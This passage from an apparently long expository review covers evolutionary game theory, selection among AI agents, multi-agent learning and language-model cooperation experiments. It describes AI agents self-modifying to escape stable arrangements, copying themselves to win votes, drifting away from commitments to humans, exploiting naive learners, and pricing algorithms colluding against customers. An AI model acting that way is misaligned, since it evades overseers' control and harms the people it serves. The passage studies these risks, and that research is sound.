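With 100 groups of up to 10 members, selection between groups favors cooperation if the benefit is more than 1.1 times the cost. With 10 groups of up to 100, the benefit has to be more than 11 times the cost. At the ratio of 3.5 used earlier for Nowak's other rules, the maximum group size must be less than 2.5 times the number of groups. Migration makes the condition stricter, because defectors can move into cooperative groups.

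Even strong selection between groups needn't produce groups in which everyone cooperates. If a hunt needs five hunters, a sixth uses energy without bringing in more food. *Beneficial laggards* found that when a joint task needs only a certain number of contributors, cooperators and free riders can coexist stably. In another model of selection at two levels, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* found that cooperators sometimes survived in the long run only because cheaters had appeared.

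### How larger organisms suppressed conflict

In a "major evolutionary transition", such as cells forming bodies or insects forming colonies, individuals that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For the larger unit to last, the within-group term of the Price equation has to be close to zero. That happens if the members hardly differ, or if their differences don't affect who reproduces.

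Animal bodies use both methods. Nearly every animal grows from a single fertilised cell, so its cells start out genetically identical. Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. A mutant cell in the liver may multiply and harm the body, but its descendants normally die with the body.

Honeybee colonies rely more on policing. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. The queen doesn't direct this policing, and no worker has special authority to carry it out. A major transition places individuals within a larger unit and usually divides work among them, but honeybees show that it doesn't have to produce a chain of command.

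### Managers who profit from cooperation

Stewart, whose work comes closest to the strong claim, argues that powerful managers drive this process. A manager here is anything that can constrain the members of a group without being easily constrained by them, such as the genetic material that controls a cell's chemistry or a ruler who controls a territory. A manager that takes a share of what the group produces benefits from suppressing free riding.

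Suppose 20 members produce 1 each when they don't cooperate and 2 each when they do, and a manager takes a tenth of the output. Enforcing cooperation raises the manager's income from 2 to 4, so the manager gains if enforcement uses less than 2. Managed groups may then face a cooperation dilemma among themselves, and a higher-level manager could profit by solving it. Repeating this step produces nested cooperation on a growing scale, which Stewart considers the direction of evolution.

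This explains who bears the burden of enforcement, but only if the manager expects to stay. The cooperative group in the example produces 40 a year. A manager could take 4 every year, or seize all 40 once and ruin the group. Taking 4 a year yields more only if the manager expects to last more than ten years.

We can also infer little from the argument about how well the members do, which depends on their outside options, as in the models of leadership. Once a single organisation covers the whole planet, no rival groups remain for selection to act on.

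Evans and colleagues extend the pattern of major transitions to AI. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than from better individual brains. They point to larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. They expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents.

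They also propose "institutional alignment", which means controlling AI agents through roles and rules as well as training each agent to behave well. A courtroom works no matter who fills the roles of judge, attorney and jury. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, while AI systems in other branches of government check the department. This arrangement is more like honeybees policing each other than a single manager controlling everyone.

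### Groups that failed or lived off others

Both arguments draw mainly on groups that succeeded, but cooperative groups also collapse. In a 2003 experiment by Paul and Katrina Rainey, bacteria produced a sticky substance that held them together in a mat at the surface of a liquid, where there was more oxygen. Mutants that stopped making the substance grew faster and spread through the mat, which weakened until it sank.

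Whole lineages have also returned to smaller units. Yeasts live as single cells but descend from multicellular fungi, and some solitary sweat bees descend from social ones. Most organisms are still single-celled. The largest organisations have grown over time, but life started with very small units, so even undirected change would have produced some larger ones.

Other lineages exploit the cooperation of a larger unit. One cancer began in a dog that died thousands of years ago and has survived by spreading to other dogs. In South Africa, a line of Cape honeybee workers that clone themselves has invaded colonies of another subspecies since about 1990. The invaders lay eggs and do little work. The host colonies collapse, and the line survives by moving to new ones.

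This record supports a narrower claim than Stewart's. Large cooperative units can arise and last for a very long time where something suppresses conflict inside them, but most lineages never formed such units, and some that formed them later lost them. Evans and colleagues offer no model of when a society of AI agents would suppress conflict and when it would collapse as the bacterial mat did.

### Lineages that choose how many copies to run

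Unlike bees and bacteria, which don't calculate how many offspring to have, the owner of an AI system can calculate how many copies of it to run. Vallier (2025) develops a theory of such cases in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*. The players are lineages, which are enduring agents or owners that decide how many copies of themselves, or of their sub-agents, to run as temporary workers. Each lineage picks the mix of agents with the highest return, and lineages that earn more from their computing resources then receive more of those resources.

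Suppose a lineage has 100 units of compute and 40 slots, each of which can hold one running agent. It can choose from three types:

- executors, which use 1 unit and return 1;
- generalists, which use 3 units and return 2;
- planners, which use 6 units and return 4.5.

| Mix | Compute used | Slots used | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 executors** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **30 generalists and 10 executors** | 100 | 40 | 70 |
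| **16 planners** | 96 | 16 | 72 |
| **12 planners and 28 executors** | 100 | 40 | 82 |

The last mix is the best possible. A lineage made up only of executors runs out of slots and leaves compute unused, while one made up only of planners runs out of compute and leaves slots unused. The best mix contains no generalists because the lineage can replace any five of them with two planners and three executors, which use the same 15 units of compute and five slots but return 12 instead of 10.

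Vallier's general result is that there are normally no more surviving types than binding constraints, meaning limits that the lineage reaches. Here the binding constraints are compute and slots. A third, such as memory, could allow a third type to survive.

Vallier also predicts a "barbell" of many executors that use few resources, a few planners that use many, and nothing in between. This prediction is less general. If a generalist returned 2.5 instead of 2, the best mix would be 30 generalists and 10 executors, with no planners. Vallier's own numerical example doesn't produce a barbell either, because its planner returns more than its executor per unit of each resource.

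The calculation assumes that each agent's return doesn't depend on which others are running. A planner with nobody to carry out its plans would still earn 4.5. So the result explains why a lineage might run different kinds of agent, but not why planners would direct executors.

### Stability across several levels

Vallier then asks where selection among lineages leads. Under the replicator dynamics, the average payoff changes at the rate

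$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + E.$$

The variance $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ measures how much payoffs differ between types, and it pushes the average payoff up because better-paid types spread. The term $E$ is the effect of their spreading on everyone's payoffs. Vallier proves that the average never falls if $|E|$ is always smaller than the variance.

The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, then with the payoffs used earlier the variance is $x(1-x)$ and the average payoff changes at the rate $-x(1-x)$. So $E$ is $-2x(1-x)$, twice the size of the variance. Vallier's stability results therefore apply only after some other mechanism has weakened the dilemma.

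Selection may also act on several levels at once, for example on lineages and on the rules that allocate compute among them. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the payoff variances at two levels. In a simple case where the only harmful effects run between levels, the average payoffs rise at rates of at least

$$V_1 - g_{12}V_2 \quad\text{and}\quad V_2 - g_{21}V_1.$$

The numbers $g_{12}$ and $g_{21}$ measure how strongly change at one level can disturb the other. Vallier puts them in a "gain matrix" and calculates its spectral radius, which shows whether repeated disturbances shrink or grow. For two levels, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{g_{12}\,g_{21}}$, and the system is stable if it is below 1.

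If the cross-effects are 0.5 and 1.5, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. A disturbance that passes through both levels comes back at 75% of its original size. To prove stability, Vallier looks for a weighted sum of the two averages that can't fall. Weights of 10 and 6 work here:

$$10(V_1 - 0.5V_2) + 6(V_2 - 1.5V_1) = V_1 + V_2 \geq 0.$$

One cross-effect can therefore be greater than 1 if the other is weak enough. If the two cross-effects are 0.8 and 1.5, the spectral radius is 1.10, a disturbance can return 20% larger, and no positive weights work.

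Vallier states that systems are stable only when the spectral radius is below 1, but the proof shows just that a radius below 1 is sufficient. A particular system with a radius above 1 may still stabilize, because the cross-effects are worst-case limits.

### Engineered preferences and self-modification

One of Vallier's negative results is that giving AI agents good preferences at the start isn't enough to keep a population of them aligned with human interests. If aligned agents get lower payoffs than unaligned ones, and selection depends only on payoffs, the ratio of aligned to unaligned agents shrinks exponentially. With a payoff gap of 0.1, a population that starts 99% aligned falls to 50% aligned after about 46 units of time.

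This follows directly from the assumption that alignment lowers earnings, which the theorem doesn't prove. Vallier lists three ways to avoid this outcome: stopping agents from competing for resources, creating institutions that reward aligned behaviour, or limiting how agents can change.

The second result is that agents able to modify everything about themselves and their rules can escape any stable arrangement. For example, they could strengthen the cross-effects until the spectral radius exceeded 1. But agents that can escape a stable arrangement won't necessarily choose to. The theorem is best read as a limit on what a designer can guarantee without restricting modification.

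Copying also undermines voting. If 60 agents favour one proposal and 40 favour another, the minority can win a majority vote by making 21 copies of its members. Vallier proves that no voting rule meeting four basic fairness conditions can rule out this kind of manipulation. Vallier suggests restricting who can create voters, weighting votes by computing cost, or replacing voting.

### Which preferences survive

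*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines one way to make aligned behaviour advantageous. In its model, AI farmers grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to brew beer. Each farmer decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farmers who invest more take over more of the farms that become vacant.

Generosity toward humans is harder to sustain than ordinary cooperation, because beer given to humans doesn't help any farmer. A group of generous farmers expands more slowly than a group of selfish ones, so both terms of the Price equation, selection within groups and selection between them, work against generosity. Generous farmers can protect themselves only by seeing other farmers' principles before trading and refusing to deal with selfish ones.

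Simple altruists lose to selfish farmers, who trade just as often and invest more. Refusing to trade with selfish farmers doesn't solve this permanently, because nobody penalises a farmer who stops refusing (the second-order free-rider problem again). Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can break down, starting with the top rule, while a rule that refers to itself ("trade only with those who follow this whole rule") resists rare newcomers.

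If norm enforcers give away half their beer, they do better than selfish farmers only while selfish farmers make up less than a third of the population. Chance and repeated mutation therefore shift the population towards selfishness more easily than away from it. In a population of ten with very rare mutations, norm enforcers would dominate only about 0.2% of the time.

Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares and excludes others only when its own type is common enough. When its type is rare, it behaves like a selfish farmer, so it isn't at a disadvantage. With two types and very rare mutations, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time if they give away at most half their beer and share only when they make up at least two thirds of the population.

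Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model, gpt-6-luna, made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a written constitution, which it revised after every round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| **Refuses selfish partners** | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
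| **Norm enforcer** | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic norm enforcer** | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than farmers who only refused selfish partners, but only slightly more beer in total, because they turned down so many trades. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions, and averaged about 6% for the first three by the last 20 rounds. The farms weakened their commitment to humans, added conditions to it or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best, but rarely dropped it outright.

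These simulations used a deliberately fast rate of evolution. In every round, 40 farms changed hands and each farm had a 25% chance that one of its principles would be rewritten from scratch, so the results don't show how fast real systems would drift. Together with Vallier's theorem, the results suggest that partner choice can slow selection against preferences that put their holders at a disadvantage, but only while enough agents enforce it and can see others' principles.

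### Language models competing for compute

Chassang's farms are not really copies, because the simulation assigns them and one language model makes all their decisions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studies models that do reproduce. Each is a small neural network trained to output text containing the code for training its own offspring, and errors in the text act as mutations.

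Hintze had 100 of these models compete and gave each the same budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The original model used 15.6 trillion to train itself and another trillion to produce each offspring, so it could have 24. The next generation consisted of 100 offspring drawn at random from all those produced. At first only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies of their parent, and most of the rest couldn't reproduce. After 16 generations, 92% were exact copies. Two mutations, which made models slightly larger and faster at learning, had spread to every surviving model.

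In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how little compute they used in training. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18. Competition for compute can therefore destroy a population if the measure of success leaves out something the population needs.

Exact copying creates a different problem by preventing adaptation. In a further set of experiments, models passed on their weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and the copying program mutated them slightly. Twelve populations independently evolved a change that switched this mutation off. They no longer produced harmful mutants, but they also couldn't adapt any further, because both terms of the Price equation are zero without variation.

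None of these models could help or harm another except by taking its place, so the experiments don't test cooperation. They also used tiny networks. When Hintze had a language model with 0.6 billion parameters train a new one from scratch, the offspring recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on standard tests, after roughly two days of training on a high-end chip. Large models can copy their weights exactly with very little computation, but the copies don't vary. Hintze suggests that a model could copy itself and then train the copy further on an inherited collection of texts that changes over the generations, though nobody appears to have tried this.

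## Whether learning agents find the cooperative equilibrium

Many artificial agents learn their strategies through reinforcement learning. The folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist for patient players, but two agents that start with random behaviour have to find one by trial and error, and they often find mutual defection instead.

### Why separate learners drift towards defection

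The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this assumption holds only while the others do not change their behaviour, so it fails when they are learning too.

In a basic method called Cross learning, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After an action earns $u$, the agent moves that action's probability a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $x$, and its average payoffs are $u_C$ from cooperating and $u_D$ from defecting. When it cooperates, $x$ rises by $\alpha u_C(1-x)$ on average, and when it defects, $x$ falls by $\alpha u_D x$. The expected change per round is therefore

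$$x \cdot \alpha u_C (1-x) - (1-x)\cdot \alpha u_D\, x = \alpha x(1-x)(u_C-u_D).$$

If we divide the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 by 3 to fit the scale, defecting earns 1/3 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. The change is then $-\frac{\alpha}{3}x(1-x)$, which is a slower version of the replicator equation for the one-shot dilemma. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent that starts out cooperating 99% of the time cooperates only half the time after about 1,400 rounds. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross learning follows the replicator dynamics more closely as the step size shrinks.

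Another common method, Q-learning, estimates what each action is worth. Garrido-Merchán explains that one version of it follows the replicator dynamics with an extra term for experimentation, which acts like mutation. A "temperature" sets how much the agent experiments. At a temperature of 0.5, agents playing the original dilemma settle at 12% cooperation, but only because they keep experimenting.

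These results are for agents without memory. Agents that remember the last round can reciprocate, but they may not learn to. Suppose agent A cooperates with probability $q$, plus an extra $r$ if agent B cooperated in the last round, while B cooperates at random in a share $y$ of rounds. Their long-run averages are

$$\text{A: } 1 + 2y - (q + ry), \qquad \text{B: } 1 - y + 2(q + ry).$$

B gains by cooperating more only if $r$ is above 1/2. Before training, A's moves hardly depend on what B did, so $r$ starts near zero and B learns to defect. A could prevent this by raising $r$, that is, by reciprocating more, but this only lowers A's payoff until B's behaviour changes. A would benefit later, once B had learned to cooperate, but an independent learner ignores its effect on what the other agent learns.

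Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996. The learners found the best reply to tit for tat, for which $r$ is 1, but had much more trouble learning to play against one another. Those that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and experimented for longer.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating may also be harder or easier to learn than defecting, which a payoff table doesn't show. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this with two simple video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but once the rival is out, the shooter has all the apples to itself.

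After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, agents had little reason to fight because one agent couldn't collect them all.

More patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering because they put more weight on the apples they could collect after removing a rival. Patience helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can retaliate, but these agents based their moves only on what they could currently see, so they couldn't retaliate for earlier attacks.

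Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. They compared only two network sizes, but the result suggests that more capable learners may not always be more cooperative.

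### Taking the other agent's learning into account

In "opponent shaping", an agent considers how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this called LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters that determine two agents' behaviour, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their long-run payoffs. If each agent has a single parameter, LOLA changes agent 1's by

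$$\Delta\theta_1 = \alpha\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} \;+\; \alpha\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}.$$

The parts of this equation are:

- $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_1$: how agent 1's payoff changes with its own behaviour, which is all that an independent ("naive") learner uses;
- $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$: how agent 1's payoff changes with agent 2's behaviour;
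- $\partial^2 V_2/\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2$: how agent 1's behaviour changes the direction in which agent 2 learns;
- $\alpha$ and $\eta$: the step sizes of agent 1 and agent 2.

In the example with A and B, A's parameter is $r$ and B's is $y$, so the three derivatives are $-y$, $2-r$ and 2. If $y$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.3, the first term is $-0.5\alpha$, so a naive A would reciprocate less. The second term is $3.4\alpha\eta$, which outweighs the first if $\eta$ is above about 0.15, and A then reciprocates more. Once $r$ passes 1/2, B learns to cooperate.

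Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit for tat 81% of the time. The table shows an agent's average payoff per round, converted to the scale used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection gives 1.

| | The other is naive | The other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
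| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method the other agent uses, so choosing between the two methods isn't a social dilemma. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumed that its opponent used LOLA, earned only 1.83 against a LOLA agent.

LOLA requires access to the other agent's parameters, which a competitor would probably hide. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored colour.

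LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to the other's attempts to shape it.

### Groups that include naive learners

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need the other agent's parameters. A "learning-aware" agent plays a long series of games with a naive partner, which updates its strategy several times during the series. The learning-aware agent updates its own only after the series ends, so it can learn from experience how its early moves affect its partner's later behaviour.

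A naive learner usually updates from many games at once, so a single move has little effect on what it learns. The new method adds up that effect over all later games. An earlier method that gave the effect too little weight led to defection in the same test.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the results depended on who trained with whom:

| Training partners | What the learning-aware agents learned |
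|---|---|
| **Naive learners only** | Extortion |
| **Each other, after learning extortion** | Cooperation |
| **Both kinds from the start** | Cooperation with each other |
| **Each other only, from the start** | Defection |

Extortion gives way to cooperation because each extortioner rewards the other for cooperating more. In the last case, no agent updates its strategy during a series, so none can observe how its moves affect another's learning. The more sophisticated agents therefore cooperated with each other only when there were also simple learners they could exploit.

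Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river, and players can temporarily freeze one another. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by earlier methods did, but they left more of it to naive partners. Those partners still earned more than they did with the earlier agents, because there were more apples and players froze one another less.

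### Cooperation through adapting within a game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation without naive learners or a special rule for shaping them. Their agents were neural networks that could remember all 100 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against simple programs that never learned. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to infer from the game which kind of opponent they faced.

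Weis and colleagues propose that this leads to cooperation in three steps:

1. Different opponents call for different replies, so an agent learns to work out how its opponent plays and adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, because an opponent can teach it to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. When two such agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. This happens first within a game, and training then makes the change permanent.

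The first step makes sense because few random opponents make cooperation worthwhile. If an opponent responds only to the agent's last move, and both of its response probabilities are random, $r$ is above 1/2 in one case in eight.

Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to adapt to its opponent within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative.

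With the full mix of opponents, agents came to cooperate under both of the learning methods tested. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning, and the other used predictions of how the game would continue. Two control experiments ended in mutual defection:

- **No need to identify the opponent:** the agents trained with the same mix but received information about who they were playing.
- **No simple programs:** the agents trained only against another learning agent.

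The first control shows that varied opponents aren't enough if agents don't need to work out whom they are facing. The second is harder to interpret for the prediction-based method, because it also changed the data those agents first trained on.

The third step was less reliable with the standard method. Pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. All the experiments used small networks and the two-player prisoner's dilemma, so they don't show whether the process works in larger groups, where it is harder to direct a response at one player.

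This is evidence for the strong claim in the case of pairs, since the agents learned to cooperate without starting from a cooperative arrangement. But a designer had to supply the simple programs, and the agents mostly defected against programs that didn't reciprocate. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents that could influence them, which is different from learning to care about others' payoffs.

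### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The naive copy updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The other copy, the "shaper", received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

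| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 3 each and exploiting a cooperator gives 4. The shaper's opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium. The shaper was profiting from an opponent that hadn't learned to stop cooperating. Giving a naive learner a count of earlier outcomes within each game didn't produce this effect alone.

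Chicken has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, and the shaper took the Hawk's role. In Stag Hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, but nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hunting hares. The shaper led its partner to the stag equilibrium, which was better for both of them.

In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so the shaper no longer gained by defecting. It then taught its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return. The same shaping ability therefore led to exploitation or cooperation, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

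### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between learning agents can leave other people worse off. Suppose two firms make a product for 8 and sell it for 10, with 50 customers each, so that each earns 100. If both raise the price to 12 and each loses five customers, each earns 180. Either firm could then earn 200 by going back to 10 and taking all 100 customers, so keeping the price high is cooperation in a social dilemma. The firms gain 160 in total, but the 90 remaining customers pay 180 more in total and ten others go without. The customers' losses don't enter either firm's payoff, so learning from profits gives a program no incentive to avoid them.

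In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. In markets with two sellers, profits typically ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but didn't disappear.

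These programs learned independently, so independent learning doesn't always end in defection. They stored their estimates in tables and experimented for a long time, two of the features that had helped Sandholm and Crites's learners. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices, which would be a very long time in most real markets.

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that the result depends on how the programs learn. Prices stayed high when a program updated its estimate only for the price it had just charged, but were much closer to the competitive level when it also calculated what other prices would have earned. Some apparent collusion may therefore come from programs not learning that a lower price would earn more, rather than from a threat of retaliation.

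Real markets also provide evidence. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, although the researchers had to use sudden changes in pricing to infer which stations had adopted it.

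## What language-model agents do in social dilemmas

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have to discover cooperation by playing the same game many times, but a language model can play from a written description of the rules. Its choices may therefore reflect the incentives in the game, its training, or the wording of its instructions.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models made over 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

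- the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier;
- a public goods game with three players, in which the pot grows by half;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, both get the lower price, and the seller who named the higher one also pays 2 to the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

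The models played each game once with no mechanism, and then with one of four. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done in earlier rounds. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knew. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

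Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation need a high enough $\delta$, and reputation also needs a full record, which includes what each partner's earlier partners had done. The resulting equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that players would want to carry out their threats if another player deviated. The proofs use variants of the grim trigger.

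For example, suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Ann delegates, Bob gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing his own move. A contract can also encourage cooperation by requiring anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

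But players don't have to delegate or sign. If everyone else refuses and defects, no player gains by doing otherwise, so universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Like the folk theorem, this result therefore supports only the weak claim.

### What the six models did

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average | After selection |
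|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, full record** | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

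Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually kept its money.

Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, although a $\delta$ of 1/2 is enough for the grim trigger to sustain cooperation in both. With three players, a model that retaliates against a defector also hurts any player who cooperated. Several models also defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Contracts avoid both problems because they change the payoffs before anyone plays, and a group needs only one good proposal.

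Reputation was the least effective. The full record, which the theorem requires, did worse than the simple one. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Their explanations often mentioned uncertainty about the partner's intentions. A full record can show whether a partner defected only to punish someone else, but the extra information seems to have confused the models more than it helped them.

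### What selection among models adds

The last column comes from replicator dynamics. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the better-scoring ones spread for 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. They couldn't do this for reputation because its scores don't come from separate matches between fixed sets of models.

Selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum when agents had repetition, mediation or contracts, and removed the little cooperation there was when they had no mechanism. Part of the reason cooperation rose is the starting mix of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\delta = 0.8$, tit for tat does better than permanent defection once it makes up more than a quarter of the population. Most of the six models reciprocated to some extent, so the population probably started well within the range from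 which selection leads to cooperation.

This is some evidence for the strong claim, but only from one starting point. The models' shares changed, but the models stayed the same and no new ones entered, so the result doesn't show whether a program designed to exploit the survivors could invade. The researchers also provided and enforced the mechanisms, and players didn't have to give up any of their payoffs for this, so the second-order free-rider problem couldn't arise.

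A high score in a mixed population doesn't guarantee survival. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst, because the mix of models it played against had changed.

### Evolution among strategies that models write

Another approach is to have a model write a complete strategy that a computer program then plays. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model's strategies then competed in a population of 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and played a randomly chosen strategy of that type in each match. Attitudes that earned more tended to spread, and each simulation ended when all 12 agents shared one attitude.

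The table gives the share of simulations that the aggressive attitude won when the prompt described the game directly. "Mistakes" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
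| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **Expected by chance** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggression did worse than chance in every column, though only slightly in the last. Selection therefore favours cooperation among these strategies, but less strongly when mistakes are common and most agents start out aggressive.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies. In the May study, each model had coded its own strategies, so a poor result could have come from poor programming. This time GPT-5.4 Mini wrote all the code. In simulations with an equal start and no mistakes, aggressive strategies won between 1% of the time (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models.

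The cooperative attitude won most often in six of the twelve combinations of Chinese model and prompt. For the Western models, it did so in ten of twelve according to the May paper and nine according to the August paper. The difference between Chinese and Western models matters little, because the neutral strategies usually cooperated with each other and with the cooperative ones. The count for the Chinese models also rose to nine when a different model wrote the code.

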